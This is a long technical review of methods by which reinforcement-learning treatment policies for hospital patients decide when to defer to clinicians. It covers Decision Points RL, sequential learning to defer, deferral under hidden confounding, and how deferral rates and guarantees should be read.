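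For one-off decisions, *Policy Learning with Abstention* finds a group of policies whose estimated values are all close to the best, then uses disagreements between them to decide when to abstain. The method can also abstain when there are two equally good treatments, however many patients received each one, because the policies can disagree about which to choose.

### How similar is similar enough?

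With continuous readings, no two patients are exactly alike, so Decision Points RL counts neighbours within a radius r. A smaller radius limits the comparison to more similar patients, whose outcomes are more relevant, but it leaves fewer neighbours and so fewer recommendations.

In the hypotension experiment, Sharma and colleagues described each patient with 29 features and took most of the weights from Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*. An intensive-care physician had helped to choose those weights by hand. Mean blood pressure, urine output, level of consciousness and recent doses have a weight of 15, whereas creatinine, a marker of kidney function, has a weight of 3. The usual formula for a weighted distance is

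d(s, s′) = √(Σ_j w_j (x_j − x′_j)²)

where x_j is the patient's value for feature j and w_j is its weight. Suppose two patients differ by one unit, on a common scale, in blood pressure, lactate and urine output, and match on everything else. With weights of 15, their distance is √45, or about 6.7, so they are neighbours at a radius of 10. If their levels of consciousness also differ by two units, the distance rises to about 10.2 and they no longer count.

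The 29 features do not include age, diagnosis or heart function, so an 85-year-old with heart failure and a healthy 30-year-old are neighbours if they have the same readings and treatment history. A high neighbour count therefore doesn't guarantee that the records contain many patients like the one being treated.

A count of 50 neighbours may also come from fewer than 50 patients. The theory counts each patient at most once, but in practice Sharma and colleagues included every neighbouring time point because this made the estimates less variable. Their training data had 28,944 time points from 500 stays, an average of 58 per stay, so a single patient whose condition barely changed could in principle supply all 50 neighbours.

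### Results in simulations

Sharma and colleagues compared their method with SPIBB and two other methods that also try to stay close to the data.

Pessimistic Q-iteration (PQI) excludes combinations of state and treatment that are rare in the records. Suppose 200 patients receive a treatment and then spread out over 100 different states, two in each. The treatment's average outcome can be estimated well from 200 patients, but PQI treats that estimate as unreliable because every later state is rare. Decision Points RL requires a minimum count only for the treatment itself, and follows each of the 200 patients to the end of the record. In a simulation built around this problem, the worst 5 per cent of PQI runs still had poor results on fairly large data sets.

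Conservative Q-learning (CQL) favours treatments that are common in the records. A second simulation had ten actions: a mediocre one that the original policy usually chose, a better one, and eight very harmful ones. CQL chose the mediocre action when its preference for common actions was strong, and sometimes chose a harmful action when that preference was weak. SPIBB was not consistently safe in this simulation either.

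In a hospital, SPIBB would also have to use an estimate of the behaviour policy. When Sharma and colleagues replaced the true probabilities with estimates on a grid of 100 squares, SPIBB's worst results deteriorated. Simão and colleagues had found little loss from the same substitution, so the effect seems to depend on the task and on how well the original policy can be estimated from the data.

The data for the grid came from a simulated expert who moved perfectly except in a few squares, where it made the worst move 90 per cent of the time. These data suit Decision Points RL well, because it can find frequent mistakes in a few places. Over 500 random data sets, its average performance matched that of the other methods, and its worst results were better than theirs. Raising N ruled out the best move in more squares, but where several moves still qualified, the policy chose a better one more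 often.

The method also performed well on five Atari video games, each with 100,000 recorded moves. In every game, the best value of N was 5, the lowest the researchers tried, compared with 20 on the grid.

### Deferring more than 95 per cent of the time

The hypotension experiment used MIMIC patients with at least seven mean arterial pressure readings below 65 mm Hg in their first 72 hours. Each of the 16 possible treatments combined one of four fluid levels with one of four vasopressor levels. The researchers learned the policies from 500 stays, used another 500 for validation and evaluated them on 1,000 more.

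With N = 50 and r = 10, Decision Points RL deferred in more than 95 per cent of cases. It was the only method whose estimated value was higher than the clinicians'. The evaluation data contain about 58 time points per stay, so the policy would make fewer than three recommendations in an average stay. Sharma and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a physician can review so few recommendations quickly.

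A policy that always deferred would have matched the clinicians exactly and therefore come second. Beating the other methods thus suggests that they departed too far from the clinicians' decisions, but it is weaker evidence that the few changes made by Decision Points RL would help patients. SPIBB had to rely on estimated probabilities here too, and the evaluation used an estimated behaviour policy that Sharma and colleagues expected to be imperfect for some patients.

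Even so, a small estimated gain from a few changes is easier to believe than a huge one. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan et al., 2025) also keeps its sepsis policy within regions that the data support, and reports estimated mortality 78 per cent lower than under clinicians. No trial of fluids or vasopressors in sepsis has found an effect nearly that large, so the estimation method probably accounts for much of the reduction.

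### How much loss does the guarantee allow?

For distinct states, the guarantee of Decision Points RL is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ρ(π) − ρ(π_b) ≥ −(V_max / (1 − γ)) × √(ln(C/δ) / N)

ρ(π) is the expected outcome under the policy and ρ(π_b) is the expected outcome under the clinicians. V_max is the highest possible value, γ is the discount factor, and C is the number of combinations of state and treatment with at least N cases.

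The square root limits how much worse than usual care a recommended treatment can be. The treatment's estimated value is at least as high as the clinicians' average, and having N patients limits the error in that estimate. Deferring adds no loss, because the patient then receives usual care. The factor 1 / (1 − γ) adds up the possible losses over the whole stay, as it does for fixed margins.

With γ = 0.99, N = 50, C = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is √(9.90 / 50), or 0.445. Multiplying by 100 gives a permitted loss of about 44 times the maximum value. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the worst possible policy would lose at most 1, so the guarantee says nothing. (The last line of the published proof has 2N instead of N, which would give about 31 times, but the steps before it support N.)

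The older guarantees are weaker still. For a typical sepsis problem with 750 states and 25 treatments, and the same γ, N and δ, the formulas give:

| Guarantee | Permitted loss, as a multiple of the maximum value |
|---|---|
| SPIBB | About 1,850 |
| SPIBB as tightened by Wienhöft and colleagues | About 400 |
| Decision Points RL, with 1,000 qualifying combinations | About 44 |

SPIBB's bound grows with the number of states, including those in which clinicians never treated anyone. Decision Points RL counts only the combinations that reach the minimum number of patients, which is a theoretical improvement. But with C still at 1,000, N would have to be about 99,000 before the permitted loss fell below the maximum value. Limiting the loss to five percentage points of survival would require about 40 million patients for each combination.

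Part of the problem is that the formula allows for a loss at about 100 decisions, even if the policy nearly always defers. If the policy made one recommendation per stay, the same reasoning would limit the loss to 0.445, or about 45 extra deaths per 100 patients. Three recommendations, roughly the highest average in the hypotension experiment, would raise the limit above 1 again.

For continuous readings, the guarantee has an extra term, 3ε_r, where ε_r is the largest difference in true value between neighbours. Hospital records don't show this difference, and it may be large if the radius is wide enough to include 50 neighbours.

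### Why small counts can still work

In practice, researchers tune N. Wienhöft and colleagues calculated that even their tighter bounds require over 10 million cases per combination in a problem with only 100 states. They called this infeasible and used much smaller counts in their experiments, which still produced safe improvements in three simulated problems.

The bounds must hold for the worst possible problem, and most problems are much easier. Ignoring treatments with only a few cases already removes many of the lucky results that cause errors in ordinary algorithms. The simulations are good evidence for this benefit because researchers can run the resulting policy and measure how well it does.

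But in a simulation, the state usually contains everything that determines what happens next. In hospital records, clinicians may have chosen a treatment for reasons that the data don't show, and raising N doesn't correct for that. In the 2022 study by Zhang and colleagues, two of the three learned policies recommended no treatment in the two decision regions with the most severe hypotension. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have seen no way to save these patients, and that the algorithm learned that treatment brought little benefit. The treatments had met the minimum of 20 similar patients, but the data still didn't show whether treatment was useless or had gone to patients who were already dying.

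## When should the policy defer because the clinician will do as well or better?

A minimum count of similar patients measures how well the records support a treatment, but not whether the clinician at the bedside would choose a better one. Some policies therefore compare their own choice with the clinician's. A recommendation only gives the clinician more to read if both choices lead to about the same outcome, and it can do harm if the clinician's choice leads to a better outcome.

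### Deferring where the choice makes little difference

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, studied loop diuretics, drugs that relieve fluid in the lungs by making the kidneys remove salt and water. Their data covered 36,570 stays at a Michigan hospital by adults who arrived through the emergency department and needed oxygen within 24 hours, so this was not an intensive-care cohort. The policy's options each morning, for up to eight days, were to give a loop diuretic that day or not.

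The PROP-RL method sorted the daily records into 60 states. Its policy deferred in states it classed as unimportant, where neither option changed the expected outcome by more than a set threshold. Decision Points RL would not defer in such a case if both options had enough data.

The policy deferred in 36 of the 60 states, recommended the clinicians' usual choice in 22 and a different one in two. In those two states it always recommended a diuretic, which clinicians had given only about a third of the time. On the 6,805 test stays, it made a recommendation on 41 per cent of days and changed the treatment on 7 per cent.

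The headline result, a fall in estimated mortality from 3.8 to 2.2 per cent, applies only to the 2,152 test stays that passed through at least one of the two states where the policy went against usual practice. Across all the test stays, estimated mortality fell from 6.2 to 5.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a negligible rise to a fall of about one percentage point. Both estimates amount to about 35 fewer deaths, so nearly all of the apparent benefit comes from the stays that include those two states.

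Patients in those states were about six years older than average and had signs of mild kidney impairment, which Lee and colleagues think may have made clinicians hesitate. They argue that these patients could still benefit because they had high levels of BNP, a blood marker linked to fluid overload. But in one of the two states, average BNP was barely higher than in the whole population (406 against 397). If clinicians gave diuretics only to the patients who seemed fit enough for them, those patients might have done better even without the drugs.

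It is also uncertain how many of the 36 unimportant states are true ties. An average state had about 3,770 recorded days in the training data. If clinicians gave diuretics on half of those days and 5 per cent of patients died, the margin of error for the difference in mortality would be about 1.4 percentage points. That is far smaller than in the sepsis studies, but still large relative to a mortality of 5 per cent. The researchers also tuned the threshold for estimated performance, so the number 36 doesn't measure how often diuretics make no difference.

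Lee and colleagues could evaluate their policy much more reliably with deferral. When they removed it, no policy reached an effective sample size of 10 per cent of the validation data, their minimum for a usable estimate. With deferral, the final policy had an effective sample size of 3,168 from the 6,805 test stays. As with the hypotension policies, the sample is large partly because the policy often copies clinicians. The larger sample makes the estimate steadier but is not evidence that deferral helped patients.

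### Deferring before the patient deteriorates

In learning to defer, a system learns which decisions to hand to an expert. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) presents a method that accounts for the later results of each decision. Most earlier methods consider only the immediate result, so they may hand over a patient only once treatment is already failing.

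It starts with a fixed policy, perhaps one learned at other hospitals that regulations don't allow local staff to change. Local records show how patients respond there and what local clinicians do. The method leaves the policy alone and learns only when to defer. It defers in a given state at a given time if

P(V_wait < V_defer − c) > τ

V_wait is the expected total reward if the fixed policy chooses the treatment now, and V_defer is the expected total reward if the clinician does. In both cases, the system can still defer at later steps. The penalty c represents the clinician's time and attention, and τ is a threshold between 0 and 1.

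The calculation runs backwards, because the value of waiting depends on what the system will do next. Suppose that a patient in septic shock is stable, two decisions remain, and c is two points on a scale where survival is worth 100. At the second decision, the results per 100 patients are:

| Patient's condition | Survive under the fixed policy | Survive under clinicians | Defer? |
|---|---|---|---|
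| Stable | 95 | 95 | No |
| Deteriorated | 40 | 60 | Yes |

At the first decision, the fixed policy would give more fluid, after which 30 of 100 patients deteriorate. Clinicians would give norepinephrine, after which 10 deteriorate. Waiting is therefore worth 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 60 = 84.5, and deferring now is worth 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5. Deferring now is still better after subtracting the two-point penalty, which leaves 89.5.

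A method that evaluated only one step ahead would miss the benefit of deferring at the start. Nobody dies between the two decisions, so the immediate results are the same either way and deferral doesn't seem to justify its penalty. The method would defer only after the patient had deteriorated, which would save six more patients per 100 than never deferring, but seven fewer than deferring at the start.

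The example treats the probabilities as known, but the records give only estimates. The method therefore draws many plausible versions of how patients respond to treatment; Joshi and colleagues used 200. Suppose that only 20 local patients received each treatment, and six deteriorated after fluid and two after norepinephrine. The true rates could be closer together or further apart than the observed 30% and 10%. By a rough calculation, deferring now would be better in about 170 of the 200 versions, even after subtracting the penalty for deferring. The estimated probability that deferring is better is then 0.85, and the system defers if τ is below 0.85.

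The cost c sets how much better the clinician must be, and the threshold τ sets how sure the system must be of this before it defers. Joshi and colleagues suggest a smaller cost in critical care than in chronic care. With almost no records of either treatment and a small c, the sampled versions split about evenly, so the probability is close to 0.5. A threshold of 0.4 would then lead to deferral, but a threshold of 0.6 would keep the fixed policy in use even though nobody knows how well it works there. The best-performing versions in the tests all had thresholds between 0 and 0.4.

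The method also estimates patients' responses separately for each time step, which captures changes during an illness but leaves fewer records for each estimate. Over 18 four-hour blocks, the 18,750 combinations of state and treatment in the usual sepsis set-up would become 337,500, more than the number of training decisions in the AI Clinician study. A sepsis version would need far fewer states or some assumption about how responses change over time.

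### Tests in simulation and on HIV records

Joshi and colleagues did not use sepsis data. Their four tests were:

- A synthetic problem with eight states and 15 steps. The fixed policy tended to lead towards one harmful state, and the better action switched partway through.
- A diabetes simulator in which each virtual patient's response to insulin gradually changed over 24 hours. The expert was another learned policy with some random actions added.
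- Two cases built from the records of 32,960 people with HIV, whose virus can become resistant to drugs. The expert followed second-line treatment from guidelines in the first case and treatment chosen by clinical collaborators in the second.

They compared their method with a version that considered only the immediate reward, and with two older one-step methods by Madras and colleagues and by Mozannar and Sontag. Higher values are better, and the percentages show how often each method deferred:

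| Method | Synthetic | Diabetes | HIV, first case | HIV, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy alone | −1.8 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Expert alone | 5.5 | 34.2 | 14.1 | 5.6 |
| Sequential deferral | 8.0 (51%) | 36.9 (40%) | 14.8 (34%) | 8.8 (46%) |
| One-step version | 5.6 (100%) | 36.8 (41%) | 9.7 (53%) | 4.6 (34%) |
| Madras and colleagues | 5.7 (100%) | 35.4 (33%) | 3.3 (40%) | 5.0 (36%) |
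| Mozannar and Sontag | 6.4 (47%) | −15.2 (1%) | 3.8 (29%) | 4.7 (42%) |

The benefit of deferring early is clearest in the synthetic problem. The sequential method deferred in the states that led to the harmful state and scored well above the expert. The one-step version got its best score by deferring every time, so it only matched the expert. In the diabetes simulator, where treatment acts quickly, looking ahead made almost no difference.

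The HIV results are harder to interpret. In the first case, the margins of error for the sequential method and the expert overlap, so the main gain is that the expert made only a third of the decisions. Joshi and colleagues also calculated the values from a disease model they fitted to the records, not from patients' outcomes. They acknowledge that if the model is wrong, the values are wrong too. They tuned c and τ for the best value in each test, which a hospital could not do without a reliable simulator.

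Sampling 200 versions of the patient's response instead of one raised the value from 9.3 to 14.8 in the first HIV test and from 6.5 to 8.8 in the second. In the other two tests, the value hardly changed.

### Why a small share of uncertainty can still matter

Joshi and colleagues also wanted to show clinicians why the system had deferred. They split the variance of the final reward r into two parts, where μ is one sampled version of how patients respond:

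Var(r) = E_μ[Var(r | μ)] + Var_μ(E[r | μ])

The first part is aleatoric uncertainty, and the second is epistemic uncertainty, which they also call modelling uncertainty. They reported the split at the first deferral in one synthetic and one diabetes trajectory. Modelling uncertainty was 0.233 of a total of 26.19 in the synthetic trajectory and 34.16 of 3,418.17 in the diabetes trajectory, about 1 per cent in each.

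They conclude that more data would generally not remove the uncertainty in these cases. That is true of uncertainty about how a patient will fare, but the choice between two treatments depends on their average outcomes. If 90 per cent of patients survive and survival is worth 100, the variance from chance alone is 900. If the versions disagree about the survival rate with a standard deviation of three percentage points, that adds a variance of only 9, or 1 per cent of the total. Yet three points is more than enough to hide which of two similar treatments is better, and more data would help settle that.

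Both trajectories were simulated. The researchers did not report the split for HIV, where the benefit of sampling suggests that modelling uncertainty was larger. Their calculation also holds some parameters fixed, so it may leave out part of the uncertainty. A clinician who read "1 per cent" on a screen might well trust the policy's estimates more than the data justify.

### When clinicians know something the records omit

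*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes a central problem for this field, in which the sickest patients receive different treatments for reasons that are only partly recorded. Sequential learning to defer does not solve this problem. In the earlier example, where weakened hearts show on a scan but not in the database, clinicians gave each treatment to half of the patients, and recorded survival was 90 per cent after fluid and 84 per cent after norepinephrine.

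If the fixed policy gives everyone fluid, the method would estimate that the policy saves 90 in 100 patients and that the clinicians save 87, the average of the two groups, so it would not defer. Giving everyone fluid would actually save only 80. The estimate for the clinicians is correct because it is the average outcome of the patients they treated, whatever their reasons for choosing each treatment. For a one-off decision, deferral is the only option whose value can be estimated directly from the records.

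Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams*, were the first to build a deferral method around such hidden information. Ghoummaid and Shalit (2024), in *When to Act and When to Ask*, took a different approach to the same problem, for one-off decisions between two treatments. They limit how strongly the hidden information can influence the clinician with a number Λ (lambda), the most by which it can multiply or divide the odds of treatment. If clinicians treat half of the patients with certain readings and Λ is 3, the hidden information could move that share to anywhere between 25 and 75 per cent. From this limit the method calculates a lower bound Y⁻ and an upper bound Y⁺ on the average outcome of each treatment, then compares three costs:

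cost of recommending a = Y⁺(other treatment) − Y⁻(a)

cost of deferring = Y⁻(treatment the clinician did not give) − y

Here y is the patient's recorded outcome. The policy learns to choose the option with the lowest cost for patients with similar readings. (A second version uses the upper bound in the cost of deferring and therefore defers less.)

Suppose that in the weak-heart example the bounds on survival are 72 to 92 per cent for fluid and 68 to 88 per cent for norepinephrine. In a second group of patients they are 60 to 71 for fluid and 70 to 82 for norepinephrine. Clinicians gave 90 per cent of the second group fluid, and the recorded survival was 66 per cent after fluid and 76 per cent after norepinephrine. The average costs are:

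| Option | Clinicians choose by scan | Clinicians mostly give fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend fluid | 16 | 22 |
| Recommend norepinephrine | 24 | 1 |
| Defer | −17 | 2 |

The policy defers for the first group and recommends norepinephrine for the second. A simpler rule that deferred whenever the bounds overlapped would defer for both groups, even though clinicians usually gave the second group the treatment that appears worse.

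Deferral in the first group doesn't prove that the clinicians have an advantage. The method favours them by comparing their recorded results with the worst plausible result of the alternative. If the bounds were the same but clinicians had chosen by tossing a coin, with survival of 80 and 76 per cent, the cost of deferring would be −8 and the policy would still defer.

Ghoummaid and Shalit prove that their rule does at least as well as both the clinician and the simpler rule if the patient's outcome under each treatment lies within the bounds. That condition suits continuous outcomes. But each patient's survival is either 0 or 100, and bounds of 72 to 92 contain neither value, so the guarantee does not apply to the outcome that most sepsis studies use.

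Ghoummaid and Shalit tested the method on simulated patients and on a data set about premature infants. The infants' characteristics were real, but the outcomes were simulated and one characteristic was hidden from the algorithm. The simulated expert always chose correctly if the mother had worked during pregnancy, which was true in 59 per cent of cases. The policy performed best when it deferred about 60 per cent of the time, which Ghoummaid and Shalit take as a sign that the method had learned which cases the expert handled well. The match is encouraging, but the expert's strength depended on a characteristic that was available to the algorithm, which made that strength easier to find.

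### Other ways to value a deferral

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, object that one patient's recorded outcome is a noisy basis for the cost of deferring. In their example, the bounds are 5 to 15 for one treatment and 8 to 18 for the other, and the clinician gave the second. The cost of deferring is −12 if the patient's outcome is 17 but −4 if it is 9, even though nothing else about the case has changed. Such differences average out over enough similar patients, but rare patients have few others like them.

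Their method instead trains the policy on the overlap between the two ranges. Here the overlap is 7 points wide and the ranges together span 13, so the deferral probability is 7/13, or 0.54, whatever the recorded outcome. On the infant data, the resulting policy achieved a higher value than Ghoummaid and Shalit's and deferred less than a third as often. In the simulated data, Li and colleagues also found that the older method performed much worse with the wrong Λ, whereas Ghoummaid and Shalit had reported that it was robust to such errors.

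The overlap measures uncertainty about the treatments, not the clinician's skill. In the weak-heart example, the overlap is 16 points out of 24, or 67 per cent, and it would be the same if clinicians ignored the scan. Li and colleagues' method may therefore be better at identifying doubtful decisions than at identifying good clinicians.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* values the clinician's decision even lower, as a random choice of treatment plus a small bonus. In the weak-heart example, a random choice would save 78 in 100 patients, whereas clinicians with the scan save 87. A policy trained this way could therefore recommend fluid when it should defer.

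Deferring the whole decision may also waste information that the algorithm has. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows this for one-off classification when the right answer depends on two pieces of information, such as vital signs that the system has processed and a history that only the clinician has heard. Neither the system nor the clinician can find the answer alone, so asking the clinician for the missing fact can be better than deferring. In septic shock, a system could ask whether the heart looks weak on the scan, but it could use the reply only if its training data included patients' scan results.

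### Will clinicians act as they did in the records?

All the methods that compare the policy with a clinician need a value for what the clinician will do. Joshi and colleagues assume that clinicians strictly follow the policy estimated from the records. Ghoummaid and Shalit use the treatment in the records and state that deploying the system could change how experts behave. Li and colleagues make the same assumption.

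A modest change in how clinicians treat patients could make deferring the wrong choice. In the two-step example, deferring at the start was worth 91.5 because only 10 of 100 patients deteriorated under the clinicians' treatment. If clinicians were busy with other patients and started norepinephrine later, so that 25 deteriorated, deferring would be worth 86.25. Subtracting the two-point penalty for deferring would leave 84.25, just below the 84.5 for waiting, so the system should not have deferred.

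The records also describe an average over many clinicians, but each patient is treated by whichever clinician is on duty. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians without AI advice chose an optimal treatment for complex sepsis cases only 47.1 per cent of the time, and that between them they chose nearly eight different treatments per case. In retrospective evaluation, the study's model did better than clinicians overall, but not in several kinds of complex case. Deferring such cases may be the better choice and still lead to a suboptimal treatment about half of the time.

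Over a longer stay, the clinician may also take over a patient whom the policy has treated differently from usual practice. If the policy has used more norepinephrine and less fluid for a day, the records may contain few patients in that condition, and the estimate of how well clinicians would manage them is as uncertain as the estimate for the policy. Ghoummaid and Shalit's method avoids this problem only because it covers a single decision. It also can't be transferred directly to clinicians other than those in the records, since nobody knows what outcomes their choices would have produced.

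## How is the threshold chosen, and how many recommendations are lost?

Every rule described so far contains at least one number that controls how often the policy narrows the clinician's choice. Whoever builds the policy has to pick that number, and researchers have done so in different ways:

| Rule | Adjustable number | Effect of raising it | How researchers set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal sets | Margin ζ | Larger sets | Tang and colleagues tried 0 to 0.1 and showed 0.05 as an illustration |
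| Confidence-bound and conformal sets | Error rate α | Smaller sets | Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues used a conventional 10 per cent in their simulation |
| Decision Points RL | Minimum count N | More deferral | Sharma and colleagues tried 10, 30 and 50 for low blood pressure and chose 50 |
| Decision Points RL | Radius r | Less deferral | They kept 10 because it gave the best results |
| Sequential learning to defer | Cost c and threshold τ | Less deferral | Joshi and colleagues reported the settings with the best value |
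| Deferral in unimportant states | Smallest effect that matters | More deferral | Lee and colleagues tuned it for estimated value on validation data |
| Dead-end discovery | Estimated risk that triggers a flag | Fewer warnings | Fatemi and colleagues used 15 per cent for yellow and 25 per cent for red |

These choices relied more on estimated value than on clinical judgement, although Joshi and colleagues write that clinical experts should set c because they understand the risks.

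The choice also depends on the range of values researchers try. For low blood pressure, Sharma and colleagues chose the highest N they had tried, and in the Atari games the lowest N did best. When the best setting is at the edge of the range, a better one may lie outside it. A wider search might have led to even more deferral in the hospital data.

### What recommendation coverage counts

Recommendation coverage counts every decision where the policy returns less than the full list of treatments, except for empty sets, which amount to deferral. Removing one treatment out of 25 counts the same as naming a single treatment, so coverage means little without the average set size. Coverage also depends on how the full list is defined. Suppose the records support only two of the 25 treatments in a state, and the policy returns both. This counts as a recommendation if the full list includes all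 25 treatments, but not if it includes only the two supported ones, since the policy did not narrow the choice any further.

Some studies calculate coverage by counting states instead of decisions. The two results can differ greatly because some states are much more common than others. In the 2021 study of low blood pressure by Zhang and colleagues, the largest of the 33 clusters contained 117,730 decision points and the smallest contained 13. Deferring in the smallest cluster would lower coverage by three percentage points if each cluster counted equally, but it would affect very few patients. The states in the diuretic study by Lee and colleagues were much more even in size, so the two results were close, with the policy deferring in 60 per cent of states and on 59 per cent of days.

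### From error rates to estimated values

Research on classifiers offers a standard way to set a threshold. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, Chow (1970) considered systems that can refuse to classify a case, such as a machine that reads printed characters. The best rule refuses when the probability of the most likely answer is below 1 − t. If t is 0.1, the machine refuses when that probability is below 90 per cent. Cases at the threshold have a 10 per cent chance of error, so refusing another 100 of them would avoid about ten errors. The value of t should therefore equal the harm of a refusal divided by the harm of an error.

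*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) treats the choice of threshold as a trade-off between risk and coverage. Coverage is the share of cases in which the classifier makes a prediction, and risk is the error rate among those predictions. If the classifier's confidence is informative, the error rate falls as coverage falls. A user who plots risk against coverage can pick a tolerable error rate and see how many cases the classifier would still handle.

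A treatment policy has no error rate to plot, because survival is known only days after a fluid decision and the records never show the result of a treatment the patient didn't receive.

Researchers therefore replace the error rate with an estimated value. Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025), in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, studied a one-off decision outside intensive care, namely whether to reduce diuretics in patients with heart failure who develop kidney injury. They split the value of a policy that can defer into two parts:

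V = P(recommend) × E[outcome under the recommendation | recommend] + P(defer) × E[recorded outcome | defer]

For a one-off decision like this, the second part comes straight from the records, provided that clinicians treat deferred patients as they always have.

Suppose a policy defers for 60 per cent of patients, and 75 per cent of them survive. Among the other 40 per cent, estimated survival is 90 per cent under the policy and recorded survival was 88 per cent under clinicians. Overall survival is then 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 75 = 81 per cent with the policy and 80.2 per cent with clinicians alone, a gain of 0.8 percentage points. Comparing the 90 per cent with the clinicians' overall 80.2 per cent would make the gain look like nearly ten points, because the policy made recommendations for healthier patients. A curve should therefore show the gain over clinicians in the same patients.

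The policy's curve also starts at exactly the clinicians' value, because a policy that always defers leaves every decision to them. A good classifier, by contrast, makes very few errors when it accepts only the cases it classifies with the highest confidence. As coverage grows, the policy's value may rise above the clinicians' and later fall below it.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* replaces error with regret, which is how far a policy's value falls short of the best policy in a chosen family. Abstaining is scored as a random choice between the treatments plus a bonus p, so with two treatments it scores higher than the better one when their expected outcomes differ by less than 2p. If the bonus is one percentage point of survival, the policy should abstain when the treatments differ by less than two points. A clinician can more easily discuss whether two points of survival matter than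 whether 50 neighbours is the right minimum.

### What the reported rates measure

The published rates range from under 1 per cent to over 95 per cent:

| Study | Patients | What the rate counts | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Sepsis, intensive care | More than one treatment in the set | States | 50% |
| Liu and colleagues | Sepsis, intensive care | Clinicians' treatment rejected | Treatments given | 69.9% |
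| Fatemi and colleagues | Sepsis, intensive care | Red flag 24 hours before the end of the record | Treatments given | 12.2% (died), 0.6% (survived) |
| Shirali and colleagues | Intensive care | Removed by strict pruning | Treatments on the list | 84% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Low blood pressure, intensive care | Deferral | Decisions | Over 95% |
| Lee and colleagues | Emergency admissions needing oxygen | Deferral | Days | 59% |
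| Joshi and colleagues | HIV, two test cases | Deferral | Decisions | 34% and 46% |
| Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues | Trauma, one-off decision | Deferral | Patients | 15% |
| Gutman and colleagues | Heart failure with kidney injury, one-off decision | Deferral | Hospital stays | 13%, or 35–39% under a stricter rule |

These rows should not be ranked against each other because they measure different things. Tang and colleagues' policy narrowed the choice in nearly every state, so its recommendation coverage was probably close to 100 per cent, even though half of the states had several options. The rate from Liu and colleagues measures disagreement with clinicians. A policy that prunes 84 per cent of the list could still make a recommendation every time.

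Even the deferral rates of the two policies are not comparable. The trauma policy had two options and 32,480 training records, while the low-blood-pressure policy had 16 options and 500 training stays, so finding 50 similar cases of a treatment was much harder for it.

The deferral rate also depends on choices within a study. Gutman and colleagues first deferred for patients whom clinicians would nearly always have treated the same way. They kept the 461 of 530 test stays in which the estimated probability of staying on the same dose or a higher one was between 21 and 90 per cent. Their stricter rule also deferred when a little hidden information, enough to change the odds of treatment by about 11 per cent, could make it uncertain which treatment was better. That added 139 deferrals and roughly tripled the rate. (The preprint elsewhere implies that 481 stays remained before this step, so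 the table gives a range.) The stricter rule did not allow for sampling error, and doing so would have led to even more deferrals.

In Joshi and colleagues' HIV tests, the deferral rate also depended on how they handled uncertainty. When they used one sampled version of how patients respond instead of 200, the best-scoring policy's deferral rate rose from 34 to 52 per cent in the first case and fell from 46 to 37 per cent in the second.

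### Deferring, agreeing and changing treatment

A policy that always recommended what clinicians were going to do anyway would have a recommendation coverage of 100 per cent and change nothing. A single rate therefore hides the difference between deferring, recommending usual care and recommending a change. Lee and colleagues report enough detail to separate them:

| Output | States | Test days |
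|---|---|---|
| Deferral | 36 (60%) | 31,832 (59%) |
| Recommendation to do what clinicians did | 22 (37%) | 17,901 (33%) |
| Recommendation to change treatment | 2 (3%) | 3,858 (7%) |

The states compare the policy with the clinicians' most common choice, whereas the days compare it with the treatment that each patient received.

About half of the recommended changes in treatment would move care away from usual practice, and the rest would make it more uniform. The two states where the policy opposed usual practice covered 2,940 days. Clinicians had given a diuretic on 1,022 of them, so the policy would have changed treatment on the other 1,918. The remaining 1,940 changes came from the 22 states where the policy agreed with most clinicians but the patient's own clinician had done something else. A hospital might reasonably ask for stronger evidence before accepting the changes that go against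 most of its clinicians.

To report this, Gutman and colleagues propose grouping patients by the treatment they received and by whether the policy agreed, disagreed or deferred, then giving the number of patients and the average outcome in each group.

### From decisions to patients

A policy that rarely defers can still defer at least once for most patients. A 72-hour sepsis record has 18 decisions. If a policy makes a recommendation at 95 per cent of decisions, and deferrals are independent, about 40 per cent of patients (0.95^18) get a recommendation every time, and the other 60 per cent have at least one deferral.

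The same arithmetic applies to a policy that makes a recommendation at only 5 per cent of decisions. About 60 per cent of patients receive at least one recommendation, although the average is 0.9 per stay. In Tang and colleagues' set-up, six of the 18 blocks come before the onset of sepsis, so a policy that started at onset would cover 12 decisions. In the first example, 54 per cent of patients would then receive a recommendation every time, and in the second, 46 per cent would receive at least one.

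Deferrals are unlikely to be independent, because a patient who is unusual at noon will probably still be unusual at four o'clock. The next table shows what happens when the rarer output tends to repeat. That output is deferral at 95 per cent coverage and a recommendation at 5 per cent coverage:

| Chance that the rarer output repeats in the next block | 95% coverage: patients with a recommendation every time | 5% coverage: patients with at least one | 5% coverage: average number for those patients |
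|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 40% | 60% | 1.5 |
| 53% | 62% | 38% | 2.4 |
| 81% | 80% | 20% | 4.5 |
| 100% (always the same patients) | 95% | 5% | 18 |

Clustering does not change the total number of recommendations, but it concentrates them on fewer patients. At 95 per cent coverage, more patients receive recommendations without interruption and a few receive none.

In the low-blood-pressure study, each stay had about 58 decisions and coverage was just under 5 per cent, so anywhere from about 5 to 95 per cent of patients could have received at least one recommendation. The recommendations probably cluster in some patients, so the true figure is likely to be well below 95 per cent.

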